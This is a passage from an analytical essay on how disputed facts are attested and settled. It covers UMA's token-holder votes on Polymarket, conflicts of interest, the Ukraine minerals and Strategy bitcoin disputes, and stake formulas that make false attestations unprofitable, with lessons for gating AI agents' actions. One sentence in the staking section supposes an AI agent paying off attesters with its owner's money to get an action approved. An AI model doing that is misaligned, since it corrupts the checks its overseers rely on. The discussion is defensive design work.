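Augur, an early market for bets on future events, settled bets by a vote of its token holders (Rahman, Al-Chami and Clark, 2025, *SoK*). If an attacker bought most of the tokens or bribed their holders, another vote would not help. Augur's last resort was to split the token into separate versions, one for each disputed answer, in which that answer counted as true. Token holders chose a version, and traders could then decide which one to keep using. An attacker who won the vote might therefore be left with tokens that nobody wanted.

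In 2021, Lesaege and colleagues proposed a similar split for Kleros, which had no formal mechanism for one at the time. All PNK holders would vote on the disputed case. Those who disagreed with the majority could state what share of tokens would have to leave with them before they moved to a separate version. Someone who required at least half would stay if only 39 percent were willing to leave. This would let people leave after an obvious fraud without splitting the system over every honest disagreement.

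The split would not save the victim of the original attack. The majority's version would still decide who got the money in the disputed case, so an attacker with most of the tokens could collect it. The punishment comes later, when buyers abandon the attacker's version, and it falls on whoever holds the tokens. A briber who had rented votes without buying tokens would lose nothing. Schuh's design has no split and instead has each group of jurors stake a separate token, so that capturing one group does not give an attacker control of the others.

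After a split, the final reviewers are the traders, exchanges and developers whose choices decide which version of the currency survives, including developers whose contracts rely on it. They have no duty to study the evidence and pay no fine if they choose badly. They can probably recognise a blatant lie about who won an election, but they are unlikely to examine the quality of Bob's website, and nobody would split a currency over it. In a small case, the final reviewer is the last panel the losing party can afford, which may be the first three jurors.

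## Polymarket and UMA: disputes decided by token holders with money at stake

UMA, the oracle used for most bets on Polymarket, lets everyone who has staked its token vote on a dispute, and those voters may have bet on the answer. Kleros, by contrast, draws a small panel of jurors and lets the losing side appeal. According to Chepkova's *Polymarket's Arbitration Model Faces Conflict-of-Interest Questions* (2026), Polymarket's move to UMA in 2022 strengthened its argument that it was a decentralised offshore system outside the US futures regulator's jurisdiction.

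A typical Polymarket contract issues Yes and No tokens in pairs, each pair backed by $1. The winning token pays $1 and the losing one pays nothing. The governed action is the release of this money, and the attestation is the answer to the contract's question. A wrong answer therefore pays the traders who were wrong instead of those who were right.

### How an answer becomes final

UMA runs an optimistic oracle, which accepts an answer unless somebody objects. A proposer submits an answer with a bond, which they can lose if the answer is wrong. If nobody challenges the answer within a short window, it becomes final, and the contract pays out based on the proposer's answer alone.

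A challenger also has to post a bond. After the first challenge on Polymarket, the software normally sets the disputed answer aside and asks the question again, and a new answer typically arrives within an hour. If someone challenges the new answer too, UMA's token holders vote on the question. *Resolution Is Not Settlement, Part I* (Nechepurenko, 2026) found that settlement then took a median of about three to four days, depending on the version of the contract.

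The voters have four options: Yes, No, an even split, or too early to answer. Each vote counts in proportion to the tokens behind it. According to the newsletter essay *Strange Judges*, UMA fines voters who are in the minority. Voters therefore have the same incentive as Kleros's jurors to predict the majority.

A gate for an AI agent could use the same method and let a payment through if nobody objects within a few hours. Most requests would then need no review, but the method works only if somebody with a reason to object is watching. The losing side of every Polymarket bet has such a reason, but a company paying invoices may have nobody who would notice a false delivery receipt in time.

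### One dispute in a hundred

Nechepurenko reconstructed this process from blockchain records up to 30 November 2025. Challengers had disputed 1,604 of the 159,447 proposed answers, or about 1 percent. Only 253 of these disputes came after the software had reissued the question, which is the stage when a dispute normally leads to a vote.

The low rate shows that UMA can settle most questions without a vote. Most of the answers are probably right, since many contracts concern sports results or prices that anyone can look up. But the rate does not show how many accepted answers were wrong, because an unchallenged error looks the same in the records as a correct answer.

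A challenger also has to predict how token holders will vote. If a challenger risks a hypothetical $500 bond to win $250, a challenge pays on average only if the chance of winning is above two-thirds. A trader who is certain of the facts but expects the largest token holders to vote the other way would do better not to challenge. Someone with a large bet has more to gain and might challenge at lower odds.

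Many disputes concern the timing of an answer rather than contested facts. *The Oracle Is Not Enough* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that more than half of the challenges it studied were to answers that proposers had submitted before the contract's specified resolution time.

The 1 percent figure also counts a contract on a minor tennis match the same as one that attracts hundreds of millions of dollars. The newsletter Market Briefs reports that disputes in one year covered close to 2,000 contracts and roughly $5 billion. In April 2026, 230 contracts went to a UMA ruling, up from 79 six months earlier. Polymarket was growing quickly then, so the increase doesn't show that a larger share of its contracts led to disputes. Polymarket told The Wall Street Journal that only 0.2 percent of contracts lead to disputes, according to a summary on Webull.

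### Who votes, and what they have bet

In a survey first posted in October 2025, Rahman and colleagues found that the five largest UMA wallets controlled 45.6 percent of the votes. The top 13 controlled more than 65 percent, enough to pass a result. If a result needs 65 percent, the top five could also block any answer they opposed, since all the other wallets together had only 54.4 percent. The number of people behind these wallets could be smaller or larger than the number of wallets, because one person can control several wallets and one wallet can hold tokens for many people.

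According to Chepkova's summary of a May 2026 Wall Street Journal analysis, the ten largest wallets held more than half of the voting power in most disputes, and at least 60 percent of active voters had direct links to Polymarket accounts. In roughly one dispute in five, at least one voter had a financial stake in the outcome.

Barron's (2026) found conflicts to be much more common. In 36 of a random sample of 50 contracts that UMA voters had decided over four months, some voters had active bets on the contract, and all of them voted in line with their bets. The gap between this result and the Journal's one in five is too large to be chance. It may be partly because Barron's sampled only contracts that went to a vote, while the Journal's figure covers disputes more generally.

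A voter whose vote matches their bet may still be honest, since someone who sincerely believes the answer is No has reason both to buy No and to vote No. A better test would compare the votes of people who had bet on a question with the votes of people who had not. If both groups voted alike, the bets probably had little effect.

A large voter can also profit without changing the result. In one case, according to Barron's, the price seemed to move because a voter with roughly 10 percent of the vote announced a Yes vote on Discord, a chat platform. A voter who expected that reaction could buy Yes shares, make the announcement and sell before the ruling. Secret ballots would not prevent this, because voters could still announce their choice.

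DL News examined the wallets of prominent members of another chat group, Poly Alpha, and found that the members had won thousands of dollars in disputed contracts and rarely lost money on them. One member, Kylasa, was among the ten biggest winners in seven recent disputes. Kylasa denied any wrongdoing and said the group only discussed trading and often disagreed about outcomes.

Some voters defend betting on the contracts they vote on. The UMA.rocks group removed a prominent member known as Scout over allegations of market manipulation. Scout admitted to regularly voting on contracts while holding bets on them, and told the Journal that the alternatives were "traders with a conflict of interest, or morons with no conflict of interest". People who bet on an obscure question probably do know more about it than those who don't. That knowledge justifies letting traders present evidence, as the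 parties to a Kleros case do, but it doesn't justify giving them votes.

A company that gates an AI agent knows who its attesters are, so it can exclude a warehouse manager who owns shares in the supplier. UMA would find a similar rule hard to enforce, because most of its voters are anonymous and a voter can bet from a different wallet.

### What deters a false ruling

As with Kleros, false rulings should reduce the value of the voters' own tokens. Liu and colleagues point out that this loss is unrelated to what a voter can gain from a particular contract, and that it does not compensate the traders who lost money.

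In a hypothetical case, a voter owns $5 million of UMA tokens and will win $500,000 if a false ruling passes. The voter loses money overall only if the ruling cuts the token's price by more than 10 percent. One bad ruling among hundreds might cut it by much less. A lower price would make it cheaper to buy enough tokens to control the next vote, and Rahman and colleagues warn that repeated attacks could create a downward spiral.

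### Ukraine's minerals, March 2025

In March 2025, traders could bet on whether Ukraine would agree to a mineral deal with the United States before April. About $7 million had traded on the contract when someone proposed the answer Yes. A challenger objected, and the question went to UMA's token holders, who upheld Yes.

Ukraine had not reached any qualifying agreement. Liu and colleagues conclude that public evidence showed this at the time and that the contract was not yet ready to settle. The voters had a suitable option, which was to declare the question too early to decide.

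No software failed, and nobody needed a stolen key. Rahman and colleagues use the case to illustrate how large holders can sway other voters. If a few large wallets openly back a false answer early, a small holder who votes for the truth can expect to lose and pay the fine. The small holder may therefore vote for the false answer even with no bet on it and no bribe.

Manipulation can cost little in such a case. Liu and colleagues note that tokens for an answer that looks wrong usually sell for little. At an illustrative price of 10 cents, $50,000 buys 500,000 Yes tokens, which pay $500,000 if the voters choose Yes. Someone who already owns a large share of UMA's tokens would not also have to buy votes. The $7 million in trading volume does not measure the possible profit, because volume counts the same token every time someone resells it.

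The losing traders had no further appeal within UMA. Liu and colleagues describe this as the basic weakness of any system in which the vote is final, because the winning answer counts as correct by definition. They propose a redesigned protocol in which a more trusted reviewer can identify a wrong vote and use the stake behind it to compensate the traders it harmed.

### Strategy's bitcoin sale, June 2026

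Strategy, formerly MicroStrategy, is known for accumulating bitcoin. A Polymarket contract titled "MicroStrategy sells any Bitcoin by May 31, 2026?" drew more than $60 million in trading. The deadline passed without any public sign of a sale. On 1 June, the company disclosed in a regulatory filing that it had sold 32 bitcoin for about $2.5 million between 26 and 31 May, its first sale since 2022.

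Proposers submitted No twice, and challengers objected both times. According to The Defiant's *$60M Polymarket Dispute Over Strategy's May Bitcoin Sale Puts UMA's Token-Voting Oracle* (2026), the Yes side argued that the rules concerned the date of the sale, not the filing. One trader had bet $19,610 on Yes at about 11 cents a token and stood to receive roughly $200,000.

Polymarket took the opposite view in a note to the voters, writing that none of the company, blockchain data or credible reporting had confirmed a sale within the contract's period. It added, "Confirmation achieved outside of the market's timeframe does not qualify." On 3 June the voters settled the contract as No, with 98.6 percent of the voting power in favour, according to The Block's *Polymarket's UMA vote upholds 'No' outcome on Strategy bitcoin sale market* (2026).

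The voters were nearly unanimous, but they may not have reached their answers independently. They had all read the same note from Polymarket, and anyone who voted against it risked a fine. If 98.6 percent of the voting power simply followed the note, the vote ratified a decision Polymarket had already made.

The same ambiguity could affect an AI agent's gate. Suppose a company's policy allows an early-payment discount if goods arrive by 31 May. The goods arrive on 30 May, but the warehouse signs the receipt on 1 June. The receipt is accurate, but the policy leaves unclear whether the delivery or the signature has to meet the deadline. A policy needs to specify both when the fact must be true and when the attestation must exist.

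### Did the traders misread the rules?

Defenders of unpopular rulings usually say that the losing traders read only the title. Polymarket's documentation partly supports this. Each contract has written rules that name a source, set an end date and explain how special cases are handled, and these rules override the title. Hart Lambur, UMA's chief executive, told DL News that UMA takes extra care when scrutinising prediction markets.

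The defence fails for the minerals contract. Its rules required an agreement, and none existed, so someone who read them carefully would have been more confident in No than someone who had seen only the headlines.

In the Strategy case, the defence is stronger but incomplete. A rule that lists acceptable evidence, such as company statements or credible reporting, sets out how voters can establish that a sale took place. It can also imply that the evidence must exist before the deadline, and traders may reasonably want a contract that can settle on time. But traders would have had to infer that requirement from the rule, whereas Polymarket's note stated it outright. Because the note describes what nobody had confirmed during the contract's period, Polymarket must have written it after the period ended, so traders could not have read it before they bet.

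The contract on whether Ukraine's president would wear a suit before July 2025 didn't define "suit", in a market that The Defiant puts at $237 million. On 25 June, Volodymyr Zelensky appeared in a jacket and matching trousers. *‘This Isn’t Decentralized,’ Says Polymarket Power User as Zelenskyy’s Suit Controversy Unfolds* reports that the BBC, the New York Post and others called the outfit a suit, but the contract was heading for No. Traders who expected Yes had not obviously misread anything, though Rahman and colleagues describe the press coverage as equivocal and note that the single-breasted jacket had patch pockets on the chest.

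### The power to word the question

Whoever writes a question decides which facts matter, and whoever clarifies it can change that decision after people have bet. Polymarket publishes clarifications on the blockchain as additional context. According to its documentation, clarifications should not change a question's fundamental intent, but somebody has to judge what that intent was.

Nechepurenko counted 1,549 clarifications by question creators up to the end of November 2025. They affected 1,350 questions, about 0.7 percent of all questions. Anyone can post a note through the same software, but only the creator's notes carry authority. The next table shows when the clarifications arrived. Its total is 1,711 because the software may submit a question more than once, so the same clarification can be counted more than once.

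| When the clarification arrived | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Before the software first asked UMA the question | 58 | 3.4% |
| After that but before anyone proposed an answer | 1,426 | 83.3% |
| After the first proposal, before a challenge or the end of the window | 17 | 1.0% |
| After the question restarted, before a new proposal | 99 | 5.8% |
| After the new proposal | 60 | 3.5% |
| After settlement of that request | 51 | 3.0% |

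Most clarifications therefore came before anyone had proposed an answer. That is better than changing the rules during a dispute, but trading had usually begun by then, because the software sends most questions to UMA when the contract opens. Another 159 cases came after a question had restarted, often because of a challenge. Nechepurenko's data record only the order of events, so they can't be used to count the clarifications that changed a result.

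A late clarification can also favour whoever reads it first. Polymarket can reduce this advantage by announcing that a clarification is coming, publishing it at a fixed hour and cancelling open orders beforehand, as Rahman and colleagues describe. These steps give traders an equal chance to react but don't compensate someone who bought Yes under a different interpretation.

Better drafting prevents some disputes. A later contract on whether Donald Trump and Vladimir Putin would hug included a paragraph defining a hug. Other questions lack a reliable source. Traders disputed whether a US strike had destroyed Iran's Fordow nuclear facility because the two governments gave different accounts and no neutral party could inspect the site. In Venezuela's presidential election, the government declared Nicolás Maduro the winner, while international media and election observers reported that the opposition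 candidate had received more votes.

In June 2026, a dispute arose on Polymarket over whether the United States and Iran had made peace. The two countries had announced an interim agreement to reopen the Strait of Hormuz, but the contract required a "permanent" end to hostilities. Dina (2026), in *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree*, reported on 15 June that the decision rested with UMA's token holders, nine of whom controlled half of the voting power.

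An attester can confirm that two governments have signed a peace agreement containing the word "permanent", but nobody can confirm on the day of signing that the peace will last. Voters can settle a question about the text by reading it. If the question is whether the peace will last, they have to make a forecast, and bets that traders placed on a fact are settled by the voters' opinions.

An administrator has the same kind of power over an AI agent's gate. They can release a payment by adding a note that "delivered" includes goods held at customs, even though the warehouse's attestation hasn't changed. A company that records every change to its policy should therefore also record every interpretation of it, along with the requests that were pending when the interpretation was made.

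### Limits on who may propose

In August 2025, proposals began to appear on a new version of the oracle, which lets UMA's managers restrict who may answer a question to a list of approved proposers. Others can still challenge the answer. Nechepurenko could not establish which past requests enforced such a list, and notes that Polymarket's user page describes proposing as open to anyone.

An approved list should lead to fewer premature answers, since members can lose their place on it. Up to November 2025, challengers disputed 0.26 percent of answers on the new version and 1.4 percent on all other versions. The list may have contributed to the difference, but the versions also covered different periods and kinds of questions.

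One address proposed 66 percent of the new version's answers in September 2025 and 45 percent in November. Challenges came from a wider group, with 39 addresses making 64 in November. A dominant proposer can make the same mistake many times, and only challengers can catch it.

In cases settled from September to November, the first proposed answer matched the final one at least 99.7 percent of the time. An unchallenged answer becomes the final answer, so it counts as a match whether or not it is correct. The match rate therefore doesn't measure accuracy, and an AI model that reproduces UMA's rulings may still get the facts wrong.

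### New contracts, and a court case

OpenZeppelin (2026) audited a further redesign in July 2026. UMA now owns the contract that connects Polymarket to the oracle and can upgrade it. UMA's staff open each question and set its bond and challenge window. Polymarket registers the question and sends clarifications. Once an answer goes unchallenged or token holders vote, an approved account called a resolver must settle the question before Polymarket can use the result.

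The audit found no critical or high-severity flaws, but it assumed that everyone with one of these roles was "fully trusted", so it did not test whether a dishonest staff member could cause harm. The contract sets no limit on how long a question can remain open, so a resolver who does nothing can delay a payout indefinitely. The contract stores Polymarket's clarifications but doesn't apply them. They affect the outcome only if voters follow them, and OpenZeppelin assumed that voters would take new rules into account immediately.

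UMA's voters are normally the final reviewers, but the audit also describes a way for Polymarket's administrator or an arbitrator to resolve a contract if the oracle process gets stuck. According to Nechepurenko, even the older contracts contained a function that let administrators settle a question manually after a safety period, although The Defiant reported during the Strategy dispute that Polymarket could not override the vote. Up to November 2025, the records show only ten administrative actions of any kind and 17 pauses or flags.

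Traders on competing platforms have to trust different parties. Kalshi, a US exchange, decides disputes itself under rules it has filed with a federal regulator, so traders rely on the company and that regulator. On Hyperliquid, a blockchain trading system, the network's operators run automated newsfeed software. Token holders don't vote, but traders still depend on the operators and on whoever chooses the data source. This approach works much better for the price of bitcoin than for disputes over definitions, such as what counts as a suit.

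Disputes have continued under UMA. On 6 December 2026, a contract about wallets thought to belong to bitcoin's inventor was in final review after challengers rejected two Yes answers, according to EconoTimes' *Polymarket Puts Bitcoin (BTC) Contract on Satoshi Wallets Into Final Review*.

Traders who lose a vote can still sue. In July, *Prediction markets are unreliable truth machines* (Vigna, 2026) reported on a lawsuit alleging that Polymarket's process for establishing the truth is open to manipulation. Polymarket's terms of use, quoted in *Strange Judges*, state that it "is not responsible for any disputes related to the resolution of any Contracts". A court could reject that disclaimer and award damages, but this would compensate the losers without stopping the wrong payout, a limitation that Rahman and colleagues observe in legal remedies generally.

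## A 2026 settlement protocol: how much stake makes a false attestation unprofitable

UMA fines voters who end up in the minority, so a majority that lies pays no fine. In 2026 Liu and colleagues proposed a redesign in which a more trusted reviewer can also take the winning side's stake. They calculated how much stake voters must have at risk for their answer to be safe to act on. The gated action is still the payout of a bet. Enough dishonest voters can still make a false answer pass, but the redesign aims to make them lose at least as much as they gain.

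When someone challenges a proposed answer, the software estimates what a false answer would be worth to an attacker and announces a reward for voting. Voters decide how much of their stake to commit to the question. If they commit too little, the software postpones the vote. Otherwise they vote, and the contract pays out at once. The stake behind the winning answer stays locked for a review period (48 hours in the researchers' tests), during which anyone can post a bond and send the answer to the reviewer.

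### The stake behind a single decision

The calculation needs two numbers. The gain from a false outcome, π, is the most an attacker could make from it, whether from their own bets or from bribes. The threshold, α, is the share of the committed stake that an attacker needs to force the outcome. The required stake is

r = π / α

Suppose a false approval is worth $6.5 million and an answer needs 65 percent of the stake to pass, as at UMA. The required stake is then $10 million. An attacker must control $6.5 million of it to force the approval, and the reviewer takes all of that afterwards, so the attacker breaks even. If voters had committed only $8 million, the attacker would need $5.2 million and would profit by $1.3 million. Lowering the threshold to half the stake would raise the requirement to $13 million. Raising the threshold would reduce the required stake, but it would let a smaller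 minority block every answer.

The $6.5 million that the attacker loses is the cost of corruption. UMA relies instead on a fall in its token's price. According to UMA, voters must wait a week to withdraw their tokens, and after a corrupt vote the price should fall before they can sell. *STAKESURE* (Deb, Raynor and Kannan, 2024) shows that a falling price deters almost nobody if an attacker offers a P plus epsilon bribe, because honest voters' tokens lose value too. In theory, the cost of corruption is then close to zero. Slashing avoids this problem because it takes money only from those who voted for the lie.

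### The same money behind several decisions

If the same $10 million backs three such decisions at once, an attacker with $6.5 million of the stake can force all three, even though each looks safe by itself. The attacker gains $19.5 million and loses $6.5 million, because the same deposit can be taken only once.

Liu and colleagues rule this out with a limit on each voter. The software divides the required stake for each decision among the voters, in proportion to what each has committed to it. A voter's shares across all the decisions add up to that voter's load, which must not exceed their stake. If voter i has stake σᵢ and has committed wᵢⱼ of the total Wⱼ behind decision j, the condition is

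Σⱼ rⱼ × wᵢⱼ / Wⱼ ≤ σᵢ

In the example, a voter who owns $2 million of the $10 million must cover a fifth of each requirement. Across the three decisions, that comes to $6 million, three times the voter's stake, so the software would admit only one of them.

Voters can still promise more than they own if others share the burden. Suppose Ann and Ben have $10 million each, and two decisions require $6 million each. Ann commits $6 million to each decision, and Ben commits $10 million to the second. Ann has promised $12 million, but her load is $8.25 million. She carries the full $6 million for the first decision and $2.25 million for the second, because Ben supplies most of the backing there.

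To prove this, Liu and colleagues divide the gain from each corrupted decision among the voters who supported the false outcome, in proportion to the stake each used. Every decision has at least its required stake behind it, so no voter's share of the gain exceeds one dollar for each dollar of stake used. The load limit keeps each voter's total share across all decisions from exceeding their whole stake. A slashed voter loses either the stake they used or their whole stake, whichever is smaller, so their total share never exceeds their loss. Adding up all the voters shows that no group can gain more than it loses, whichever decisions it attacks.

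The limit also removes most of the saving that reused stake seems to offer. Liu and colleagues prove that if voters will commit their money wherever it is needed, reused stake supports the same sets of decisions as stake that backs one decision at a time. Three decisions that each need $10 million require $30 million in total either way. Reuse mainly spares voters from dividing their money exactly among the decisions.

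### Lessons from shared stake elsewhere

Much of this analysis comes from "restaking", in which people who have already staked money on a blockchain pledge it again to other services, such as bridges and oracles. *Elastic Restaking Networks* (Bar-Zur and Eyal, 2025) reports that restaking networks held over $20 billion by early 2025. EigenLayer, the best-known network, described the danger of pledging the same stake to several services in its white paper. A service holding $2 million looks safe behind $8 million of stake if an attacker needs half of that stake. If the same people also secure ten other services of that size, they could steal $20 million from those ten and lose at most $8 million. Liu and colleagues use almost the same limit on each staker as the white paper's appendix, and their main addition is the cost of checking the facts.

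An operator who adopted Liu and colleagues' formula would be wise to require more than r, because breaking even leaves no margin for accidents. In *Robust Restaking Networks*, Durvasula and Roughgarden (2024) studied what happens when some stake suddenly disappears, for instance because a software error slashes honest people. The loss can make an attack profitable, and the slashing that follows can make another attack profitable. If attacks always cost at least 10 percent more than they gain, an initial loss of 0.1 percent of the stake can grow to at most 1.1 percent. With a 5 percent margin, it can grow to at most 2.1 percent.

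Chitra and Pai (2024) found in *How much should you pay for restaking security?* that the more stake two services share, the more profitable it becomes to attack both together. Bar-Zur and Eyal proved that checking every combination of attackers and targets is computationally hard, which makes it impractical for large networks. A load limit is quick to check, but it rejects some arrangements that are safe.

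EigenLayer has since changed its rules so that only one service at a time can slash a given unit of stake, as Eigen Labs' *Introducing the EigenLayer Security Model* explains. Each service knows how much slashable stake it has, and a fault in one service can't destroy the stake behind another. The change is now live, according to EigenCloud's *Slashing Goes Live on Mainnet*. Bar-Zur and Eyal think this gives up too much of the benefit of reusing stake. In some of their sample networks, carefully limited reuse withstood attacks better than separate pools with the same total stake.

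Eigen Labs also gives an example showing that the amount an attacker needs can differ from the amount the attacker can lose. Three operators hold 300 ether, of which a service can slash 30. If votes count by total holdings, an attacker needs 301 ether to outvote them but risks none of it. Counting only slashable stake lowers the amount needed to 30.1 ether, all of which the attacker can lose. A service can require a majority on both counts, which keeps out attackers who can't raise 301 ether, but anyone who raises that much still risks losing only 30.1.

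### Paying voters to look

Stake protects a decision only if the people who hold it check the facts and vote. Reading a contract's rules and finding the evidence takes time, and a voter with no bet on the outcome may not bother. UMA fines stakers who don't vote, but the fine depends on their stake, not on how hard the question is. Liu and colleagues instead set a reward for each question and divide it among the voters in proportion to the stake they commit.

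A fixed reward can be much cheaper than paying a rate per dollar of stake. In one of the paper's examples, a question needs $10 of backing. One voter has $100 and would spend 90 cents' worth of effort on checking, while another has $1,000 and would spend $5. The lowest rate that attracts either voter is half a cent per dollar, which attracts the larger voter and costs $5. A fixed reward of $1 attracts the smaller voter, who keeps all of it. The larger voter stays out because joining would earn at most 91 cents for $5 of effort.

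To find the smallest sufficient reward, the software ranks voters by their checking cost per dollar of stake. It adds each voter whose share of the reward would cover that cost, and raises or lowers the reward until the selected voters have just enough stake. Large holders usually come first, because checking a fact takes the same effort whether someone has $100 or $1 million at risk. One or a few of them are often enough, which keeps rewards low, and the threat of slashing still deters them from lying. Relying on so few voters does little to protect against honest mistakes, because if there is only one, that voter's misreading decides the outcome.

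The analysis also assumes that every voter has checked the proposed answer. A voter could copy it without checking and collect the reward. Large stakes discourage this, provided the reviewer would catch a mistake. With $1 million at risk, a $1 check is worthwhile if it reduces the chance of being slashed by more than one in a million. With $100 at risk, the reduction must be more than one in a hundred, so a voter may reasonably skip the check.

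### Applying the protocol to Polymarket's disputes

Liu and colleagues tested the design on past data, because a live trial would need a working market and real money. They took 3,029 Polymarket contracts that traders had challenged before June 2026 and used the open interest at the time, meaning the money bet on each outcome, as the gain from a false answer. They then compared the required stake with the stake UMA's voters held at the time. For 24 contracts, the required stake was more than UMA's voters held in total. The other 3,005, or about 99 percent, could have gone to a vote.

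For each of these contracts, the paper simulates the voters' checking costs 1,000 times and calculates the reward needed. The low-cost scenario represents an AI-assisted check, and the other two represent about 5 and 20 minutes of human work at $12 an hour. The paper also groups the contracts into 401 batches by UMA voting round and uses a more cautious method to set rewards for a whole batch.

| Scenario | Average cost of a check | Reward sufficient for 99% of single contracts | Reward sufficient for half of batches | Reward sufficient for 95% of batches | Reward sufficient for 99% of batches |
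|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low cost | $0.20 | about $20 | $3 | $22 | $200 |
| Baseline | $1 | about $120 | $13 | $109 | $1,002 |
| High cost | $4 | about $480 | $51 | $435 | $4,009 |

UMA typically requires a $750 bond from a proposer, so one forfeited bond would pay for checking nearly any single contract. This strongly suggests that checking is affordable, but the costs are assumptions and the rewards were not tested on real voters.

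The rewards also don't account for what voters lose by locking up their money. At an interest rate of 5 percent a year, locking $10 million for 48 hours costs about $2,700, far more than the reward for checking. This cost matters less to people who would have kept their tokens staked anyway, but it would matter a great deal to firms that run AI agents. *AgentCity* (2026), a design for economies of AI agents, requires stake from the agents that do the work. An honest agent would have to lock about $376,000 to take part in a $100,000 task. A recommended variant lowers this to $324,000, at a cost of about $89 a day. Small agents could pool their stake, but each would then have less to lose by cheating.

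Capacity is a more serious limit than the rewards. In further tests, Liu and colleagues found dates on which UMA's voters could not have backed a contract with $5 million at stake, which requires about $7.7 million in backing. They could not have backed the $10 million in the opening example on those dates either. The dollar value of UMA's stake has fallen since 2025, so contracts of the same size have become harder to protect.

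### Putting a ceiling on the gain

The formula is only as reliable as the estimate of π. Open interest is a sensible upper limit on the money a false answer can move within one contract, but other people may rely on the same answer. UMA's *Known Issues* calls this "parasitic usage". If a lender elsewhere pays out $5 million according to the answer to a $6.5 million contract, a lie could be worth $11.5 million, and the required stake rises from $10 million to $17.7 million. UMA can't count contracts that never registered with it. It has considered disguising its answers so that outsiders can't read them, but the method is complicated and could let attackers jam the voting. An attacker might also bet on a fall in UMA's token, and that extra gain wouldn't appear in any contract that uses the oracle. Durvasula and Roughgarden take such estimates as given in their analysis and describe producing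 them as an important open problem.

For some of an AI agent's actions, it is easy to estimate the most a false attestation could be worth. A false delivery receipt for an $80,000 invoice, for example, is worth about $80,000 to a dishonest supplier. The value of a false "no vulnerabilities" attestation is much harder to estimate because it depends on what a thief could do with the deployed software.

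The calculation also requires the question to have a correct answer. Liu and colleagues exclude ambiguous contracts, citing the disputes over Strategy's bitcoin sale and Zelensky's suit as examples. If informed people can reasonably disagree about what the question means, a reviewer who slashes one side punishes it for its interpretation. Adding stake would only raise the penalty for misjudging the reviewer's view.

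### The final reviewer

Two further assumptions are that, after the vote, someone sends every manipulated result to the reviewer in time and the reviewer punishes the right people. If only four in five manipulated results reached the reviewer, the attacker in the opening example would lose $5.2 million on average instead of $6.5 million, and the required stake would rise to $12.5 million.

The traders who lost money have a reason to report a false answer, since the slashed stake would compensate them. In its 2021 white paper, the oracle company Chainlink proposed instead that the first attester to report a false answer receive the stakes of everyone who gave it. Suppose 100 attesters deposit $20,000 each. A briber needs about half of them, so an attester who refuses the bribe and reports the others could collect about $1 million. Any of the 100 could do this, so the briber must offer each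 of them more than that. Chainlink therefore calculates that $2 million in deposits would resist a $100 million bribery budget. The calculation fails if one party secretly runs most of the attesters, because that party needs no bribes and risks only those attesters' deposits. Chainlink also acknowledges that money paid to the reporting attester isn't available to compensate victims, and suggests that users buy insurance.

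Both designs end with a reviewer whose decision nobody can appeal. Liu and colleagues don't specify who this should be. Chainlink suggests a committee of its longest-serving and most reliable operators, who have future income to protect. EigenLayer's original design had a committee of well-known people from the Ethereum community, chosen by reputation because an attacker could buy tokens to gain votes. The committee could veto a slashing but not start one. Services had to trust it not to veto deserved penalties, and stakers had to trust it to veto undeserved ones. After the change to its slashing rules, EigenLayer dropped the shared committee and left each service to make its own arrangements.

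There is a good case for a reviewer who seldom has to act. If attackers expect to lose their stake, few will attack, and the reviewer can spend far more on each case than the voters do. Chainlink points out that such a reviewer can work slowly, consult extra data sources and hire human experts. The workload could be very small. If the losers had sent a reviewer one in ten of the 253 late-stage disputes that Nechepurenko counted, the reviewer would have had about 25 cases.

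Some of those cases would be difficult because Chainlink's reviewers would have to distinguish an attester that lied from one that honestly passed on bad data, as LayerZero's attester did in the KelpDAO theft. Few companies will want the job if reviewers slash honest attesters, but if they excuse everyone who blames the data, an attacker can corrupt a data source and keep the stake.

A reviewer with this much power is also an obvious target for bribery. If $1 million persuades the reviewer to ignore a false answer worth $6.5 million, the cost of corruption is about $1 million, however much the voters have staked. The reviewer would also decide the largest cases alone, because Liu and colleagues' protocol sends a contract straight to the reviewer when it needs more stake than all the voters have. In their data, this would have happened with the 24 contracts that UMA's stake couldn't cover.

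### Actions that money cannot undo

The review punishes voters but doesn't reverse the payout. Liu and colleagues chose this so that traders could have their money immediately. This is reasonable for a bet, because the loss is money and the slashed stake can repay it. But an attacker who doesn't mind losing money can still attack, and Deb and colleagues note that in most systems the victims then get nothing, because slashing destroys the stake. They propose a stronger standard, under which no honest user loses money, and would meet it by using the slashed stake as insurance.

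Compensation is less reliable when the attacker's gain is much smaller than the victim's loss. Suppose a false security attestation lets a thief steal patient records and sell them for $65,000, while the patients and the hospital suffer $5 million in harm. With a 65 percent threshold, the formula requires $100,000 of stake. The thief's accomplices forfeit $65,000, which is enough to make the theft unprofitable but covers only 1.3 percent of the harm. An honest mistake, such as a wrong report that two drugs are safe together, could kill a patient, but the formula requires no stake in that case because nobody gains from the error.

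For such actions, the review has to come before the gate opens. A company could let its agent pay small invoices immediately but make it wait 48 hours before deleting records or releasing them to another organisation, so that anyone who objects has time to call in the reviewer. The delay would be acceptable for many of these actions but not for an urgent prescription. With this delay, the patient or customer would rely mainly on somebody noticing the problem in time and on the reviewer's judgement.

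The stake calculation also assumes that the attacker is after money. Bar-Zur and Eyal analyse an outsider, such as a hostile government, who is willing to spend a fixed sum to cause an attack. If that outsider adds $20 million to the $6.5 million gain, the required stake rises from $10 million to about $40.8 million. An AI agent that wanted an action approved for reasons other than profit would pose the same problem, because it could cover the attesters' losses with its owner's money. The owner can limit this at lower cost than the attesters can, by capping the agent's spending. With a cap of $100,000, the required stake falls to about $10.2 million.

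## The Gujarat audit experiment: inspectors paid by the plants they inspect

In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories that could pollute heavily must file a yearly report from an outside auditor. Until 2015 each plant chose its own auditor and paid the bill, so an auditor who reported too much pollution risked losing a client. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested what happens when plants lose that choice. Unlike the thefts and disputed votes, their experiment had a control group and an independent measurement of the plants' actual pollution.

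The Gujarat High Court imposed the audits in 1996, after farmers sued over industrial waste in an irrigation canal. A plant that files no report can lose its water and electricity, so staying open roughly depends on filing one. People enforced this requirement, but not very strictly. About three in ten plants filed no report in each year of the study.

The attester was a private audit firm, which visited the plant for about a day in each of three seasons, took samples and reported to the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. An auditor could lose its certification for false reports. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but an honest audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000. Many auditors were evidently not taking all the samples. A false report was cheaper to produce than a true one, and corruption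 cost little more than the price of the audit.

### How the trial worked

The study covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, Gujarat's two largest cities, in 2009 and 2010. The researchers put 233 randomly chosen plants under new rules and left the other 240 under the old ones.

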